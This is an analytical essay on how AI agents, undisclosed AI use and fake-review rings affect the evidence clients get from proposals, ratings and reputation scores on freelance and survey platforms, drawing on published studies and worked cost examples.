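Researchers have overestimated the number of bots before. In 2022, Webb and Tangney judged that fewer than 3 percent of the responses they had collected on MTurk came from humans. The Association for Psychological Science's *The Biggest Threat to Online Data Collection Is Humans, Not Bots* describes later work by Leib Litman, a cofounder of CloudResearch, and his colleagues, who looked for the source of such bad data. They showed MTurk workers with a history of poor answers pictures of objects that have different names in American and Indian English, such as an eggplant, which is called a brinjal in India. 96 percent of the workers gave the Indian names. The team also invited suspicious respondents to video interviews and found real people, many of whom spoke little English. These studies show that a strange or careless answer is weak evidence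 of a machine, but they ended in 2023, before browser agents were on the market, so they can't rule out agents today.

*Will online behavioral research follow the fate of online survey research?* (Van der Stigchel, Strauch and colleagues, 2026) reports the same problem on Prolific, where 39 participants did a standard attention experiment in which people respond to a target on the screen as quickly as they can. Human reaction times usually have a long tail of slow responses, and one slow response is often followed by another. A person's times also tend to vary more in the conditions where they are slower on average. Several participants' data lacked one or more of these features and looked more like data the researchers had simulated with a simple program. The researchers suspected bots and called for routine screening of all online reaction-time data, including published data.

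In *Online behavioral studies are safe for now*, Chetverikov reanalyzed the data and compared it with results from a similar task that people had done offline. He concluded that the concerns were unfounded, since unusual reaction times don't imply a bot, and argued that it wouldn't pay to develop a bot for one experiment. In *Online behavioral studies are vulnerable to agentic AI*, Van der Stigchel and colleagues accepted that their markers couldn't establish the presence of bots, but they made videos of bots they had created through prompting alone carrying out three typical experiments. That weakens Chetverikov's economic argument, because an operator who only has to write a prompt has almost no development costs to recover. The 39 participants still provide no good evidence that agents were at work on Prolific.

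MTurk had by far the highest rates, so now that it has closed, an average across today's platforms should be lower than one from 2025. But its workers and operators may have moved to other platforms. Xu and Malkin, Gordon and colleagues, and Zhang and colleagues all collected their data before the closure, so their low figures for those platforms don't reflect any such move.

### Why freelance platforms are harder to measure

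Survey researchers can study AI use because they control the survey page, which can record every keystroke and paste. A manufacturer who orders a translated manual receives a finished file, which may look the same whether a translator typed it, corrected a machine's draft or sent that draft unread. The manufacturer also sees the proposal and the messages, but an AI agent can write those too.

It is also harder to find out what human work would have looked like. Zhang and colleagues were able to give 211 people the same survey in person, but freelance jobs differ from one another and take much longer. Hiring 200 freelancers at $200 each, the median price in the Remote Labor Index, would cost $40,000, and the auditor still would not know who or what had produced each file.

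Neither side of a freelance contract gains much by reporting AI use. A freelancer who admits to handing over the whole job risks a refund claim and a bad review. A dissatisfied client can complain about the quality without proving how the work was done. Few of the freelancers Hwang and colleagues surveyed would volunteer that they had used AI, so a count based on disclosure would miss most AI use. Upwork and Fiverr also have less reason to look for it than Prolific does, because they allow AI and earn money from the contract whether or not the freelancer uses it. Prolific sells answers from humans and can advertise a low rate of AI agents.

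The survey figures are a poor substitute for figures on freelance work, and it isn't clear whether they would be too high or too low. Agents can answer surveys well but still fail at most freelance projects, which should keep their share of freelance work down. However, freelance work pays much more, which could push their share up. An agent that costs $6.23 per task loses money on a $1 survey, but that cost would hardly matter on a $200 translation.

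## What do ratings and proposals still tell a client about a worker?

When a client on a freelance platform chooses among fifty bids, nearly everything the client knows about the bidders comes from their proposals and records. Proposals have lost much of their value as evidence because AI tools can write well-tailored ones in seconds. Records still help to predict how a job will turn out, but only a little. They also describe an account's past work, and an operator can replace the person or AI behind the account overnight, a weakness that matters more with AI workers than with people.

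### Why nearly everyone has five stars

Ratings were too generous long before AI agents existed, a problem economists call reputation inflation. *Reputation dependent pricing strategy* (2021), a study of a Chinese marketplace, cites figures from eBay and Uber. The median eBay seller had 100 percent positive feedback, and the seller at the tenth percentile had 98.21 percent. Nearly 90 percent of Uber trips in Chicago in early 2017 got five stars. These figures are old and second-hand, but *Designing Informative Rating Systems* (2018) describes the same problem across online platforms, where average ratings are so high that they barely separate good participants from bad ones.

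*Reputation Inflation*, a paper by the economists Filippas, Horton and Golden, gives two reasons why ratings become inflated. Buyers know how much ratings matter to sellers and don't want to harm them, and they also fear retaliation. Upwork's delayed release of feedback addresses the fear of retaliation, but not the reluctance to harm sellers. That is one reason to ask for private feedback too, as Upwork does for its Job Success Score. A client who publicly gives five stars to a pleasant but mediocre translator may be more honest in private. The more the two kinds of feedback differ, the less other clients can learn from the public stars.

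Rating inflation makes five-star reviews much weaker evidence of a freelancer's quality. Suppose good freelancers get five stars on 98 percent of their jobs and mediocre ones on 90 percent. Ten five-star reviews in a row then raise the odds that a freelancer is good by a factor of only 2.3. If mediocre freelancers got five stars on half their jobs, the same ten reviews would raise the odds by a factor of more than 800.

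Better-designed rating forms can help. *Designing Informative Rating Systems* reports a randomized trial on a large online labor platform, which added new questions to the form clients fill in after a job. The answers were phrases instead of stars, and most were positive, so a client could be polite without choosing the top one. This reduced rating inflation and made the ratings substantially more informative.

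Where ratings remain inflated, they favor workers whose work is only adequate. An AI agent that produces a usable translation of a manual may get the same five stars as an excellent translator, even if every review is genuine. Approval rates on microtask platforms have the same problem, which is how so many AI users on MTurk could have rates above 98 percent.

### The newcomer's problem

A new freelancer has no ratings. A client who hires one takes a risk, but the resulting review mostly helps the freelancer and later clients. Clients therefore have too little reason to try newcomers, and some good freelancers never get a first job.

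The economist Amanda Pallais studied this kind of hiring failure on oDesk, now Upwork. *Barriers to AI Adoption* (2025) mentions her 2014 paper as an example of field experiments on the platform. *Human Capital, AI, and Labor Commoditization* (Siddiq and Zhang, 2026) cites it as evidence that building a reputation early can increase later hiring. If clients could already judge newcomers well, a first review would make little difference.

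In *Making Talk Cheap*, Galdin and Silbert (2025) estimated how much clients valued different kinds of workers before ChatGPT came out, using coding jobs on Freelancer.com with budgets between $30 and $250. When workers had equal ability and asked the same price, clients valued one with a high reputation about $87 more than one who had never been hired. That is a large disadvantage for new workers, since the average bid was $149. Clients even slightly preferred workers with a poor reputation to those with none.

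More than a quarter of workers appeared willing to pay to be hired. Galdin and Silbert think this is because their estimates leave out the future value of a job, which may matter most to workers who are still building a reputation.

Competition among newcomers has since increased. Workers who had never been hired sent 12.5 percent of applications before ChatGPT's release and 20.7 percent afterwards. The average job drew 63 applications, up from 29, and the chance that any one application would win fell by more than half. An operator whose agent costs little to run can take the first few jobs at a very low price more easily than a human newcomer who has to pay rent. But the agent still has to do those jobs well enough to earn good reviews.

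### What a good proposal used to show

A proposal is a newcomer's best chance to make up for a missing record, because it concerns the job at hand instead of past ones. To find out how much proposals mattered, Galdin and Silbert collected about 61,000 job posts from January 2021 to July 2024, with 2.7 million applications, and had a language model grade proposals on nine criteria. Five concerned tailoring, such as whether the worker had read the details of the post and understood how complex the task was. The other four covered general qualities, such as clear English and relevant experience. A proposal could score up to 18 points, with tailoring counting double. It got no points for tailoring if the worker had copied more than 96 percent of it from another of their own proposals.

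Before ChatGPT, a proposal that scored one standard deviation higher improved a worker's chance of being hired as much as bidding $26 less. Clients had good reason to prefer higher-scoring proposals, because workers who spent longer reading the post and writing the proposal got higher scores and, if hired, were more likely to finish the job with a five-star rating. On average, a worker took only about a minute and a half from opening the job post to sending the application.

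It may seem odd that ninety seconds of writing could reveal anything about programming skill. Galdin and Silbert explain it with a model based on the economist Michael Spence's 1973 theory of signaling. In Spence's theory, a costly action can reveal a hidden quality if it costs less for people who have that quality. The model has five steps:

1. Each worker knows two things that the client doesn't: c, the lowest payment for which they would do the job, and a, their ability to do it.
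2. The worker chooses a bid b and an amount of effort e to put into the proposal. The effort costs e² / (2 exp(a)), whether or not the worker gets the job. An extra minute therefore costs an able worker less, presumably because they understand the task more quickly.
3. Effort produces a more tailored proposal, but with some luck involved. The score is s = K + g log(e) + noise, where K and g depend on the kind of worker.
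4. The client sees the bid, the proposal and the record, but not the effort. From the proposal and the record, the client estimates the worker's ability, and then weighs this estimate against the price. The client also has some preferences that have nothing to do with ability, and may decide to hire nobody.
5. Workers anticipate all this. They choose the bid and effort that maximize P(b, e) × (b − c) − e² / (2 exp(a)), where P is the chance of being hired.

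Suppose an extra minute spent on a proposal raises the chance of being hired by two percentage points, and the job would bring a profit of $50. The minute is then worth $1. A worker who understands the task at once, and for whom the minute costs 60 cents, will spend it, but one who finds the job post confusing, and for whom it costs $1.50, won't. A client can therefore infer that the writer of a carefully tailored proposal is probably able. In the estimated model, the correlation between proposal scores and ability was 0.55.

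If both workers have a free tool that writes the proposal for them, both will send a well-tailored one, and the client can no longer tell them apart. The client's best guess about each worker's ability is then the average ability of workers with a similar record.

The model's main weakness is that Galdin and Silbert inferred ability from how much effort workers put into proposals, given what the workers stood to gain, instead of measuring it directly. Some of what they call ability may be interest in the job. This may not matter much to a client, since interested workers probably do better work too.

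### What happened when writing became cheap

Freelancer.com launched its proposal-writing tool in April 2023. Proposals that workers wrote with it by mid-2024 scored 11.9 on average, compared with 5.2 for proposals from before ChatGPT. Among proposals written with the tool, the link between effort and score was reversed, and those that took workers longer tended to score lower.

Clients adjusted by giving proposals less weight. By the spring of 2024, they valued a proposal that scored one standard deviation higher only as much as a $15 lower bid. Even that may have been too much, because proposal scores no longer predicted whether a worker would finish the job with five stars. The time that workers spent still predicted this, so careful workers were still more likely to do well, but clients could no longer identify them from their proposals.

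To estimate how this loss affects hiring, Galdin and Silbert simulated the market from before ChatGPT as if proposals carried no information. Workers in the top fifth for ability were hired 19 percent less often and those in the bottom fifth 14 percent more often. Able workers tended to want more money, so they suffered most when clients had little to compare except price. Among workers in the top fifth for both ability and cost, hiring fell by 24 percent.

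Clients as a group lost almost nothing in the simulation, because the workers they hired were less able but cost about 5 percent less. Workers lost about 4 percent of their gains from the market. The average for clients doesn't help the manufacturer with the manual, though, because saving a few dollars doesn't make up for wrong safety instructions.

The simulation isolates one effect of AI and isn't a forecast. In the actual data, the share of posts that led to a hire and the completion rate were 97 and 99 percent of their pre-ChatGPT levels, respectively. AI tools may also have made workers more productive, an effect deliberately excluded from the simulation.

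Cui and colleagues studied the same tool with a different method. In 5.8 million bids from January to September 2023, they could see which workers had access to the tool and which proposals were written with it. They measured tailoring by how closely a proposal's wording matched the job post. Access to the tool made proposals more tailored, with the largest gains among workers who had previously written generic ones. The tool thus narrowed the differences between workers that had made proposals informative.

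After the launch, the link between tailoring and callbacks (private conversations that a client starts with a bidder) weakened by 52 percent, and the link with job offers disappeared. Clients' distrust also affected workers who hadn't used the tool, weakening the link with callbacks by 36 percent for proposals written without it. Some of these workers may have used ChatGPT instead, but a person who still wrote every proposal by hand would have got less credit for the effort.

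The link between tailoring and callbacks fell by about half among clients who had already hired somebody for similar work, and by a little over a quarter among the rest. So clients can learn to discount a signal that has become easy to produce, and in this case they began within a month.

Human effort may still affect whether a worker gets an offer. More than three quarters of the proposals written with the tool went out within a minute of the click. When the same worker spent about three minutes longer editing, the chance of an offer was 0.29 percentage points higher, a large difference given the average of 0.44 percent. But workers probably edit more when a job suits them, so the editing itself may not be the cause.

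The change mostly helps undisclosed AI workers. An agent can write an excellent proposal for a job it can't do, and the client has no good way to tell from the text. But the operator still has to compete with many other bidders with equally polished proposals, so the worker's record matters more.

### Do clients now rely on reputation or on price?

Clients on Freelancer.com seem to have come to rely more on reputation. Cui and colleagues found that the link between a worker's reputation score and callbacks became 22 percent stronger after the tool's launch, while clients' sensitivity to price didn't change significantly. Galdin and Silbert's figures suggest that reputation also came to matter more in hiring. Among the applications that clients probably looked at, a reputation score one standard deviation higher was worth as much as bidding $28 less before ChatGPT and $46 less in 2024.

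Part of this may come from the platform's ranking by reputation score, because a client who gets 63 applications instead of 29 will probably read a smaller share of them. Workers with high scores could then get more attention even if no client decided to trust reputation more, and newcomers would be hurt just as much.

Siddiq and Zhang's results for Upwork suggest the opposite. They followed 49,610 freelancers and 2.26 million contracts from January 2021 to March 2026. For each quarter, they used each freelancer's profile to predict how many contracts the freelancer would win. They then divided each prediction into the contributions of four kinds of information: reputation, credentials such as education and past employment, the freelancer's self-description, and price. They compared how these contributions changed in fields where AI can do much of the work, such as translation, and in fields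 where it can do little, such as music production.

After ChatGPT's release, the importance of reputation fell by 2.9 percent in the most exposed fields relative to unexposed ones. The importance of credentials fell by 2.4 percent and that of self-description by 2.8 percent, while the importance of price rose by 1.1 percent. The changes were larger in the last year of the data, when the importance of reputation, credentials and self-description together had fallen by 10.1 percent and that of price had risen by 1.8 percent.

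Siddiq and Zhang call this commoditization. If AI lets a mediocre translator deliver nearly the same text as a good one, clients have less reason to pay extra for the good one. They tested the idea in two further ways. Freelancers with strong profiles had always won more contracts than those with weak ones, but by the last year this advantage had shrunk by 10.3 percent more in the most exposed fields than in unexposed ones. Demand had also shifted toward cheaper freelancers by 7.9 percent, which helps to rule out the explanation that clients had started to treat a high price as a sign of quality.

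Other research also suggests that a strong record offers little protection. *From Producing to Validating* (2026) cites a study in which experienced, top-rated freelancers in occupations exposed to generative AI fared no better than others after it arrived, and may have fared worse. In *Using the Tool That Replaces You* (2026), freelancers in Bangladesh describe prices falling as everyone gets the same tools and the work takes less time. These are their own accounts, and nobody has yet measured the effect.

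However, the Upwork study can't show whether newcomers now find it easier to get a first job, because Siddiq and Zhang included only people who had won at least one contract in 2022. UCLA Anderson Review's summary of the study, *The Declining Power of Your Human Capital in the Age of AI*, describes work going to "cheaper, less-experienced freelancers", but that shift was among established freelancers. *Using the Tool That Replaces You* suggests that platforms track the share of jobs won by new accounts, which would answer the question directly.

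### Can both results be right?

The Freelancer.com and Upwork studies conflict less than they seem to, partly because they make different comparisons. Cui and colleagues compared the same kinds of jobs before and after the tool's launch, while Siddiq and Zhang compared exposed fields with unexposed ones. If clients began relying more on reputation in every field, perhaps because they no longer trusted proposals anywhere, Siddiq and Zhang's method would have canceled out the increase.

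The reported fall in the importance of reputation also needs care, because it may partly reflect lower overall demand. The four contributions add up to the predicted demand for a freelancer by construction, and the number of contracts fell by about 7 percent in the most exposed fields relative to unexposed ones. The contributions therefore had to fall by about that much in total, as Siddiq and Zhang point out. Their stronger evidence is that price became more important despite the overall fall, and that freelancers with strong profiles lost part of their advantage.

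Timing probably matters too. Cui and colleagues' data end in September 2023 and Galdin and Silbert's in July 2024, while the effects on Upwork were largest between the spring of 2025 and early 2026. By then, AI tools were much better, and an average freelancer could produce much better texts with them.

In principle, AI can both raise and lower the value of a reputation. Clients rely more on a worker's record when AI makes proposals uninformative, but the record matters less when AI also makes workers' results more alike, because a client then loses less by choosing the wrong worker. Plausibly, the first effect appeared as soon as AI made proposals easy to write, and the second grew as the tools improved. The second effect should also be stronger in translation than in the programming jobs on Freelancer.com, where a bad choice could still mean a website that doesn't work. Nobody has tested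 this with data that include proposals, records and prices for the same jobs up to 2026.

Clients may also have changed less than the studies suggest. Siddiq and Zhang can't track individual clients, so some of the shift toward price could have come from a change in who was hiring. If the clients who cared most about quality had started using AI themselves instead of hiring, the remaining clients would look more interested in price as a group, even if none of them had changed their preferences.

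An operator can benefit whether clients choose by reputation or by price. An established account is worth more when reputation counts, and an agent with low running costs can underbid people even with a short track record. On Freelancer.com in 2024, bidding $46 less made up for a reputation score one standard deviation lower. Many human freelancers could not afford that discount on a $140 job, but an operator might be able to.

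### How much ability does a record reveal?

Galdin and Silbert estimate that the characteristics a client can observe, including reputation, explain only about 3 percent of the variation in workers' ability. They sorted workers into 56 groups by country, reputation and how soon they responded to a job post. Two workers within the same group differed in ability almost as much as two workers picked at random.

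Ability here means only the kind that workers could show through their proposals, so the 97 percent figure does not measure a record's whole value to a client. If a good reputation also indicates that someone is reliable or answers messages promptly, the model counts that apart from ability, together with clients' personal preferences. Galdin and Silbert could not separate those qualities from the preferences.

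Their data on finished jobs are more direct evidence. Among workers whom clients had hired, a higher reputation score predicted a five-star result both before and after ChatGPT, but weakly. Reputation, proposal score, price, response time and country together explained only about 5 percent of the variation in results before ChatGPT and 3 percent afterwards. The true link may be somewhat stronger, because clients had already screened out many of the workers they expected to fail. The result is also itself a rating, so it is subject to the same inflation as other ratings.

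So a work record can't fully replace the proposal, because clients learned different things from each. Cui and colleagues are more optimistic. They found no change in the share of jobs that led to a hire or to successful completion, and suggest that clients partly made up for less informative proposals by relying on work histories. But a stable hiring rate doesn't show that clients found equally good workers. In Galdin and Silbert's simulation, the share of posts that led to a hire fell only from 40.9 to 40.2 percent, while the most able workers lost almost a fifth of their jobs.

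### When someone else does the work

All of these studies treat a record as evidence about a worker. This makes sense for people, because a translator who did good work last month will probably do good work next month. People do get tired, lose interest or pass jobs to a subcontractor, but their skills rarely collapse from one day to the next. The skills behind an account run by an AI agent can change that quickly, because the operator might switch to a cheaper model or take over an account whose record a person had built.

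Suppose an account has succeeded at 48 of its 50 jobs and shows a success rate of 96 percent. Its operator then switches to a model that succeeds 70 percent of the time. After n more jobs, the average displayed rate is (48 + 0.7n) / (50 + n). This falls to 90 percent after 15 jobs, when the account has on average 58.5 successes in 65 jobs. An operator with 100 such accounts can therefore do 1,500 jobs before the average rate falls below 90 percent. About 450 of these jobs will fail, compared with 60 at the old success rate. At $200 a job, clients will have paid $90,000 for failed work, minus any refunds.

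These are averages, and a single account's record depends heavily on luck. An account that failed its first four jobs after the switch would already be below 90 percent, but fewer than one in a hundred accounts would fail all four. After 15 jobs, about half of the accounts would still be at 90 percent or more.

The better an account's old record, the longer a drop in its success rate takes to show. An account with N past jobs and a success rate r stays above a threshold t for about N(r − t) / (t − q) more jobs, where q is the new success rate. The table applies this formula to accounts that start at 96 percent, with a threshold of 90 percent.

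| Success rate after the switch | Further jobs before the average falls below 90%, with 50 past jobs | Failures among them | Further jobs with 500 past jobs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 7 | 3.5 | 75 |
| 70% | 15 | 4.5 | 150 |
| 85% | 60 | 9 | 600 |
| 90% or more | No limit | No limit | No limit |

A small decline in quality can do more damage than a large one, because it takes longer to show in the account's displayed success rate. An account whose success rate on new jobs drops to 85 percent produces twice as many failures before its displayed rate falls below 90 percent as one that drops to 70 percent. This calculation assumes clients report every failure. If some give five stars to bad work out of kindness, or don't notice the errors in the German text, the displayed rate will fall more slowly or not at all.

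One remedy is to give recent jobs more weight. *When AI Agents Compete for Jobs* (Chiu, Zhang and van der Schaar, 2026) does this in a simulated freelance market where all the workers are AI agents. Each new result reduces the weight of all earlier ones, so the score follows an agent's current ability. In one version, earlier results keep 85 percent of their weight each time. At that setting, ignoring the simulation's starting score for newcomers, the account in the example would on average fall below 90 percent after two jobs instead of 16.

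But a score that reacts so quickly is hard on honest workers. A freelancer with a 96 percent record would fall to about 82 percent after one failure and need four straight successes to get back above 90. If old results kept 95 percent of their weight with each new job, the same failure would leave the freelancer at about 91 percent, and the changed account would still fall below 90 after about five jobs. That seems a better compromise, though 100 such accounts could do several hundred jobs before their scores fell that far.

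Faster scores help less if an agent takes on many jobs at once. A person who accepts 15 translations will finish them one after another, so the first bad reviews will arrive while most of the work is still to be done. An operator can run 15 copies of an agent in parallel and deliver all the translations before any client has left a rating, so the ratings can only help later clients.

In the simulation by Chiu and colleagues, agents with top reputations also took a disproportionate share of the work because they could do several jobs at once. This was worst when all jobs needed the same skill. The work was spread much more evenly when there were more kinds of jobs and agents had a separate reputation for each.

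Separate reputations would also address the problem that success at one kind of work may be a weak predictor of success at another. Siddiq and Zhang cite earlier research showing that the value of a reputation depends on the field in which a worker earned it. This is probably even more important for AI agents, because their abilities are so uneven. An agent that makes good sound effects may be unable to transcribe a simple melody, so 50 good reviews for sound effects are poor evidence that it can transcribe music.

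A change of model can also improve an account's work. If an operator replaces an agent that has a 70 percent success rate with one that has a 95 percent rate, the old record will make the account look worse than it is. Clients lose too, because they pass over a bidder who would have done the job well.

In its transparency report for 2025, Upwork (2026) acknowledged that customers often found scores, reviews and badges hard to interpret, and that these didn't consistently reflect true performance or experience. The company planned to rebuild the system in 2026 around measurable performance, with stronger indicators of credibility for "clients, freelancers, and AI agents". It isn't clear whether the agents would use these indicators to choose freelancers or have indicators of their own. A rating tied to a specific agent and version would tell clients when the model had changed, but only if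 the operator disclosed the agent. If the operator hid it, even a well-designed score would still describe the account rather than the AI doing the work.

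## Can an operator manufacture a good record with fake accounts and reviews?

An operator can probably build a short, spotless record from fake contracts for a few hundred dollars. A review on a freelance platform normally requires a paid contract, but an operator who controls both the client and freelancer accounts pays itself and loses only the platform's fees. AI makes the text and files for a fake job easy to produce, but it doesn't hide the payments, so the harder part is concealing that the same accounts keep hiring one another.

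### Why a platform can't count on separate accounts being separate people

In *The Sybil Attack* (2002), Douceur, a researcher at Microsoft, asked how the members of a computer network can tell that two accounts belong to different parties when no trusted authority vouches for them. The only direct evidence is a task that one party couldn't do alone, such as solving two hard puzzles at the same time. Douceur proved four limits on what such tests can achieve:

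1. A party with ten times the resources of the weakest honest member can pass as ten members, because the test must be easy enough for the weakest member to pass.
2. If the tests don't all happen at once, a single party can pass any number of them by using the same resources for one account after another.
3. If q existing accounts can vouch for a new one, a party that controls q accounts can admit as many more as it likes.
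4. If honest members check newcomers at different times, even a weak party can show a different false identity to each group of q members. With 1,000 honest members and q = 10, it gets 100 false identities.

On freelance platforms, the work itself used to be a rough test of this sort. One translator can't do the work of 20 full-time translators, so 20 busy accounts suggested a fair number of real people. An operator with AI agents can keep all 20 accounts busy at once if it has enough computing power and enough jobs its agents can do.

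Douceur's result concerns systems without a central authority, but a labor platform is its own authority and can demand identity documents. *A Survey of Solutions to the Sybil Attack* describes trusted certification as the only approach that could eliminate Sybil attacks completely. But the authority must make sure that each party gets exactly one identity, and Douceur offers no method for doing that.

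### Can a better formula make false accounts useless?

If some fake accounts get in, a platform might still calculate reputations in a way that gives them no advantage. Friedman, Resnick and Sami (2007), in *Manipulation-Resistant Reputation Systems*, call ratings from fake identities "phantom feedback". The best-known result on the problem is Cheng and Friedman's (2005) proof, in *Sybilproof reputation mechanisms*, that no symmetric rule for calculating reputations is safe from such attacks.

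A rule is symmetric if it depends only on the pattern of ratings, so that swapping the names of the accounts would change nothing. A plain average of star ratings is an example. Symmetry is a problem because an operator with enough accounts could copy the entire market, giving every real freelancer and client a false double and having the doubles rate one another exactly as the originals do. A symmetric rule must give each double the same score as its original, so the operator would own an account tied with the best freelancer on the platform. According to the lecture slides *Network Economics* (Loiseau, 2016), the result holds even if the attacker can add only one account. The only symmetric rules that resist such attacks are useless ones, such as giving everybody the same score.

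Suppose five accounts form a ring in which each can act as both client and freelancer, and each hires the other four once and gives them five stars. That makes 20 reviews, and each account has a perfect average from four different clients. An honest translator with three five-star reviews and one four-star review has an average of 4.75 and ranks below all of them. Giving more weight to reviewers with good reputations would make the problem worse, because every account in the ring has a perfect one.

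A platform can avoid this by starting from accounts it has good reason to trust, such as businesses that have hired on the site for years, and counting trust outward from them. One such rule, maximum flow, treats each rating as a pipe with a limited capacity. An account's score is the largest amount of trust that can flow to it from the trusted accounts. If no trusted client has hired anyone in the ring, all five accounts score zero, however often they praise one another. If a trusted client hires A and gives it a rating worth one unit, A can pass this trust on to B, and B to C, but only one unit enters the ring, so none of the five can score more than one. An honest translator with similar ratings from three trusted clients scores three.

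Maximum flow limits the score of any single false account, but not how many accounts can reach a modest score. All five accounts in the ring can score one, although only A has done a real job, and so could 500 accounts connected to A. *Achieving Sybil-Proofness in Distributed Work Systems* (Stannat, Ileri and colleagues, 2021) therefore compares the total gain of all the false accounts with the honest work that the attacker put in. By that measure, maximum flow is still vulnerable. This matters for AI workers because their operator may well prefer a hundred acceptable records to one outstanding one.

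A stricter platform could make all the accounts behind A share its one unit of trust, but honest freelancers who depend on the same client would then have to share that client's trust too. Counting trust outward also hurts beginners, who often work for clients as new as themselves and so would score zero, like the ring.

AI agents also weaken the approach because it relies on honest clients' trust being hard to get, and an agent can get it by doing easy jobs well. An operator with a hundred accounts might have each one make sound effects for a trusted client, then use the accounts to take on work that the agent can't do.

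Few platforms publish enough about their reputation formulas for outsiders to judge how well those formulas would resist a ring of fake accounts. In *Provably manipulation-resistant reputation systems*, Christiano (2016) proposes a system with a mathematical guarantee and observes that many existing systems rely on secret algorithms, low stakes or side information that helps identify malicious users. Labor platforms have plenty of side information because they process the payments.

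### Does requiring a purchase stop fake reviews?

The best evidence on fake reviews comes from hotels, restaurants and consumer products. It suggests that requiring reviewers to buy first makes fraud more expensive but doesn't end it.

In *Promotional Reviews* (2014), Mayzlin, Dover and Chevalier compared hotel reviews on two travel websites. Anyone could review a hotel on TripAdvisor, but Expedia accepted reviews only from people who had booked at least one night at the hotel through Expedia in the previous six months. In October 2011, Mayzlin and colleagues collected reviews of 2,931 hotels listed on both sites in the 25th to 75th largest US cities.

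They compared hotel ratings on TripAdvisor and Expedia instead of trying to identify individual fakes. TripAdvisor's average was lower, at 3.52 stars compared with 3.95, but this could simply mean that the sites had different users. So they looked at whether the gap varied with a hotel's incentive to cheat. A fake review helps only one hotel, but if the fraud is exposed, it can damage every hotel with the same owner. An owner with a single independent hotel therefore has less to lose than a company with dozens.

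The results fit this reasoning. Mayzlin and colleagues estimate that on TripAdvisor, where the average hotel had 120 reviews, an independent hotel with a small owner had about seven more fake positive reviews than a chain hotel with a large owner. A hotel close to such an independent had about six more fake negative reviews than an isolated hotel. These estimates assume that TripAdvisor's users didn't like independent hotels more, or their neighbors less, than Expedia's users did. They also measure only the difference in fraud between hotels, so the total number of fake reviews could be larger.

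Like the owner of many hotels, an operator with a hundred accounts has more to lose from cheating, but only if the platform can connect the accounts. After an executive at one hotel in Ireland solicited positive reviews, TripAdvisor put a warning on that hotel's page and also removed reviews from other hotels in the same group. If a labor platform can't see who is behind the accounts, cheating on one puts only that account's record at risk, and a large operator has as much reason to cheat as a hundred small ones.

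*Fake It Till You Make It* (Luca and Zervas, 2016) used restaurant reviews that Yelp's filter had marked as suspicious as a proxy for fakes. These made up about 16 percent of the total, which is only a rough guide to the amount of fraud because a filter will miss some fakes and catch some honest reviews. Restaurants were more likely to commit fraud when they had few reviews or had recently received bad ones. New freelancers are in much the same position, and so is an operator whose agent has just failed a few jobs.

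### How sellers buy reviews on Amazon

Many fake reviewers on Amazon actually buy the product. For *Exploiting Social Media for Fake Reviews*, He, Hollenbeck and Proserpio sent research assistants into private Facebook groups where sellers recruit reviewers. A reviewer orders the product and posts a five-star review, and the seller then refunds the price through PayPal, sometimes adding a commission. The products usually cost $15 to $40, according to an article from the American Association for Physician Leadership. The seller also receives the money from the sale, so it loses less than the full refund and pays only for the goods, the fees and any commission.

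The researchers followed about 1,500 of these products. After sellers began recruiting reviewers, the average weekly rating rose from 4.3 stars to a peak of 4.5, and the number of new reviews nearly doubled. Many sellers also cut prices or advertised more at the same time, so the effect of the reviews alone is hard to isolate. But in March 2020, Amazon deleted an unusually large number of reviews, and some sellers happened to be recruiting reviewers then. The researchers used these sellers as a comparison group and estimated that fake reviews improved a product's sales rank by about 16 percent.

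The effect on ratings didn't last. Within eight weeks after recruiting ended, the average weekly rating fell from 4.4 to 4.1 stars, mainly because more customers left one-star reviews. The decline suggests that most of the products were poor. Some economists had proposed that good sellers might buy reviews to get started, much as they would buy advertising, but then honest customers should have kept the ratings high.

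A fake record would help an AI worker in a similar way, by attracting real clients until their ratings reveal the quality of its work. How long that takes depends on how good the agent is. A competent agent could use fake reviews to get hired as a newcomer and then earn real ones.

Sellers in the Facebook groups bought only positive reviews. To attack a competitor, a seller would have had to pay full price for the competitor's product, and all the other sellers would have shared the benefit. Freelancers face the same problem. An operator who hires a rival translator for $50 to leave a one-star review loses the whole $50, and most of the clients who then avoid that translator will hire someone other than the operator.

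### What would twenty fake reviews cost?

Suppose an operator's client account posts a small translation job, hires the operator's freelancer account and deposits $50. The freelancer account delivers a file, and the client account approves it and leaves five stars. The operator gets its $50 back minus the platform's fees. If the platform keeps a share f of each contract's price P, counting the fees on both sides, and each client account costs a to set up, then n reviews from m client accounts cost

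n × f × P + m × a

Fees differ between platforms and sometimes between contracts. If they total 20 percent, twenty reviews on $50 contracts cost 20 × 0.2 × $50 = $200. The cost would be $100 at 10 percent and $300 at 30 percent. Twenty separate client accounts, at an assumed $10 each, would add $200. The operator doesn't need the full $1,000 in contract payments up front, because it can reuse the same money.

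By comparison, Galdin and Silbert estimate that having a high reputation instead of none was worth about $87 per job on Freelancer.com. If twenty reviews were enough for such a reputation, an operator could recover $200 in three jobs and $400 in five. The comparison is rough because the estimate comes from small coding jobs, and twenty reviews may not be enough on every platform. Still, the fees alone seem far too low to deter anyone who plans to use an account for long.

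Fake jobs can also make up for real failures. To keep an account's displayed success rate at t when the agent's true success rate is q, the operator must add (t − q) / (1 − t) fake jobs for every real one. The table shows what this requires if the platform displays a simple average and the operator wants to keep it at 90 percent.

| Agent's success rate on real jobs | Fake jobs per real job | Cost per real job, at $10 in fees per fake |
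|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4 | $40 |
| 70% | 2 | $20 |
| 80% | 1 | $10 |
| 85% | 0.5 | $5 |

If the real jobs pay $200 each, even an agent that fails half the time could maintain a 90 percent success record for $40 per real job, a fifth of the price. Refunds to dissatisfied clients would probably cost more.

The calculation assumes that a $50 job counts as much as a $200 one. If the platform weighted results by the amount paid, the operator with the 70 percent agent would need eight fake $50 jobs for each real one, at a cost of $80. If the platform ignores contract size, the operator can use $10 contracts and pay only $2 in fees for each review, unless there is a minimum fee.

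The platform collects its fee on fake contracts as well as real ones. He et al. raise the same concern about online stores, which may profit from fake reviews that increase sales. In the long run, a platform loses if clients stop trusting its ratings, but that loss is harder to see in a quarterly report than the fees.

### Can a platform find the ring?

Traupman, a computer scientist, argues that if a platform can't keep false accounts out, its best defense is to detect them and discount their ratings. The Amazon data show how this might work. *Detecting fake review buyers using network structure* (He, Hollenbeck and colleagues, 2024) compared the products from the Facebook groups with 2,714 competing products and linked any two that shared a reviewer. Two ordinary products rarely share many reviewers because they draw on millions of customers. Sellers who buy reviews all recruit from the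 same limited pool, so their products are more likely to share reviewers.

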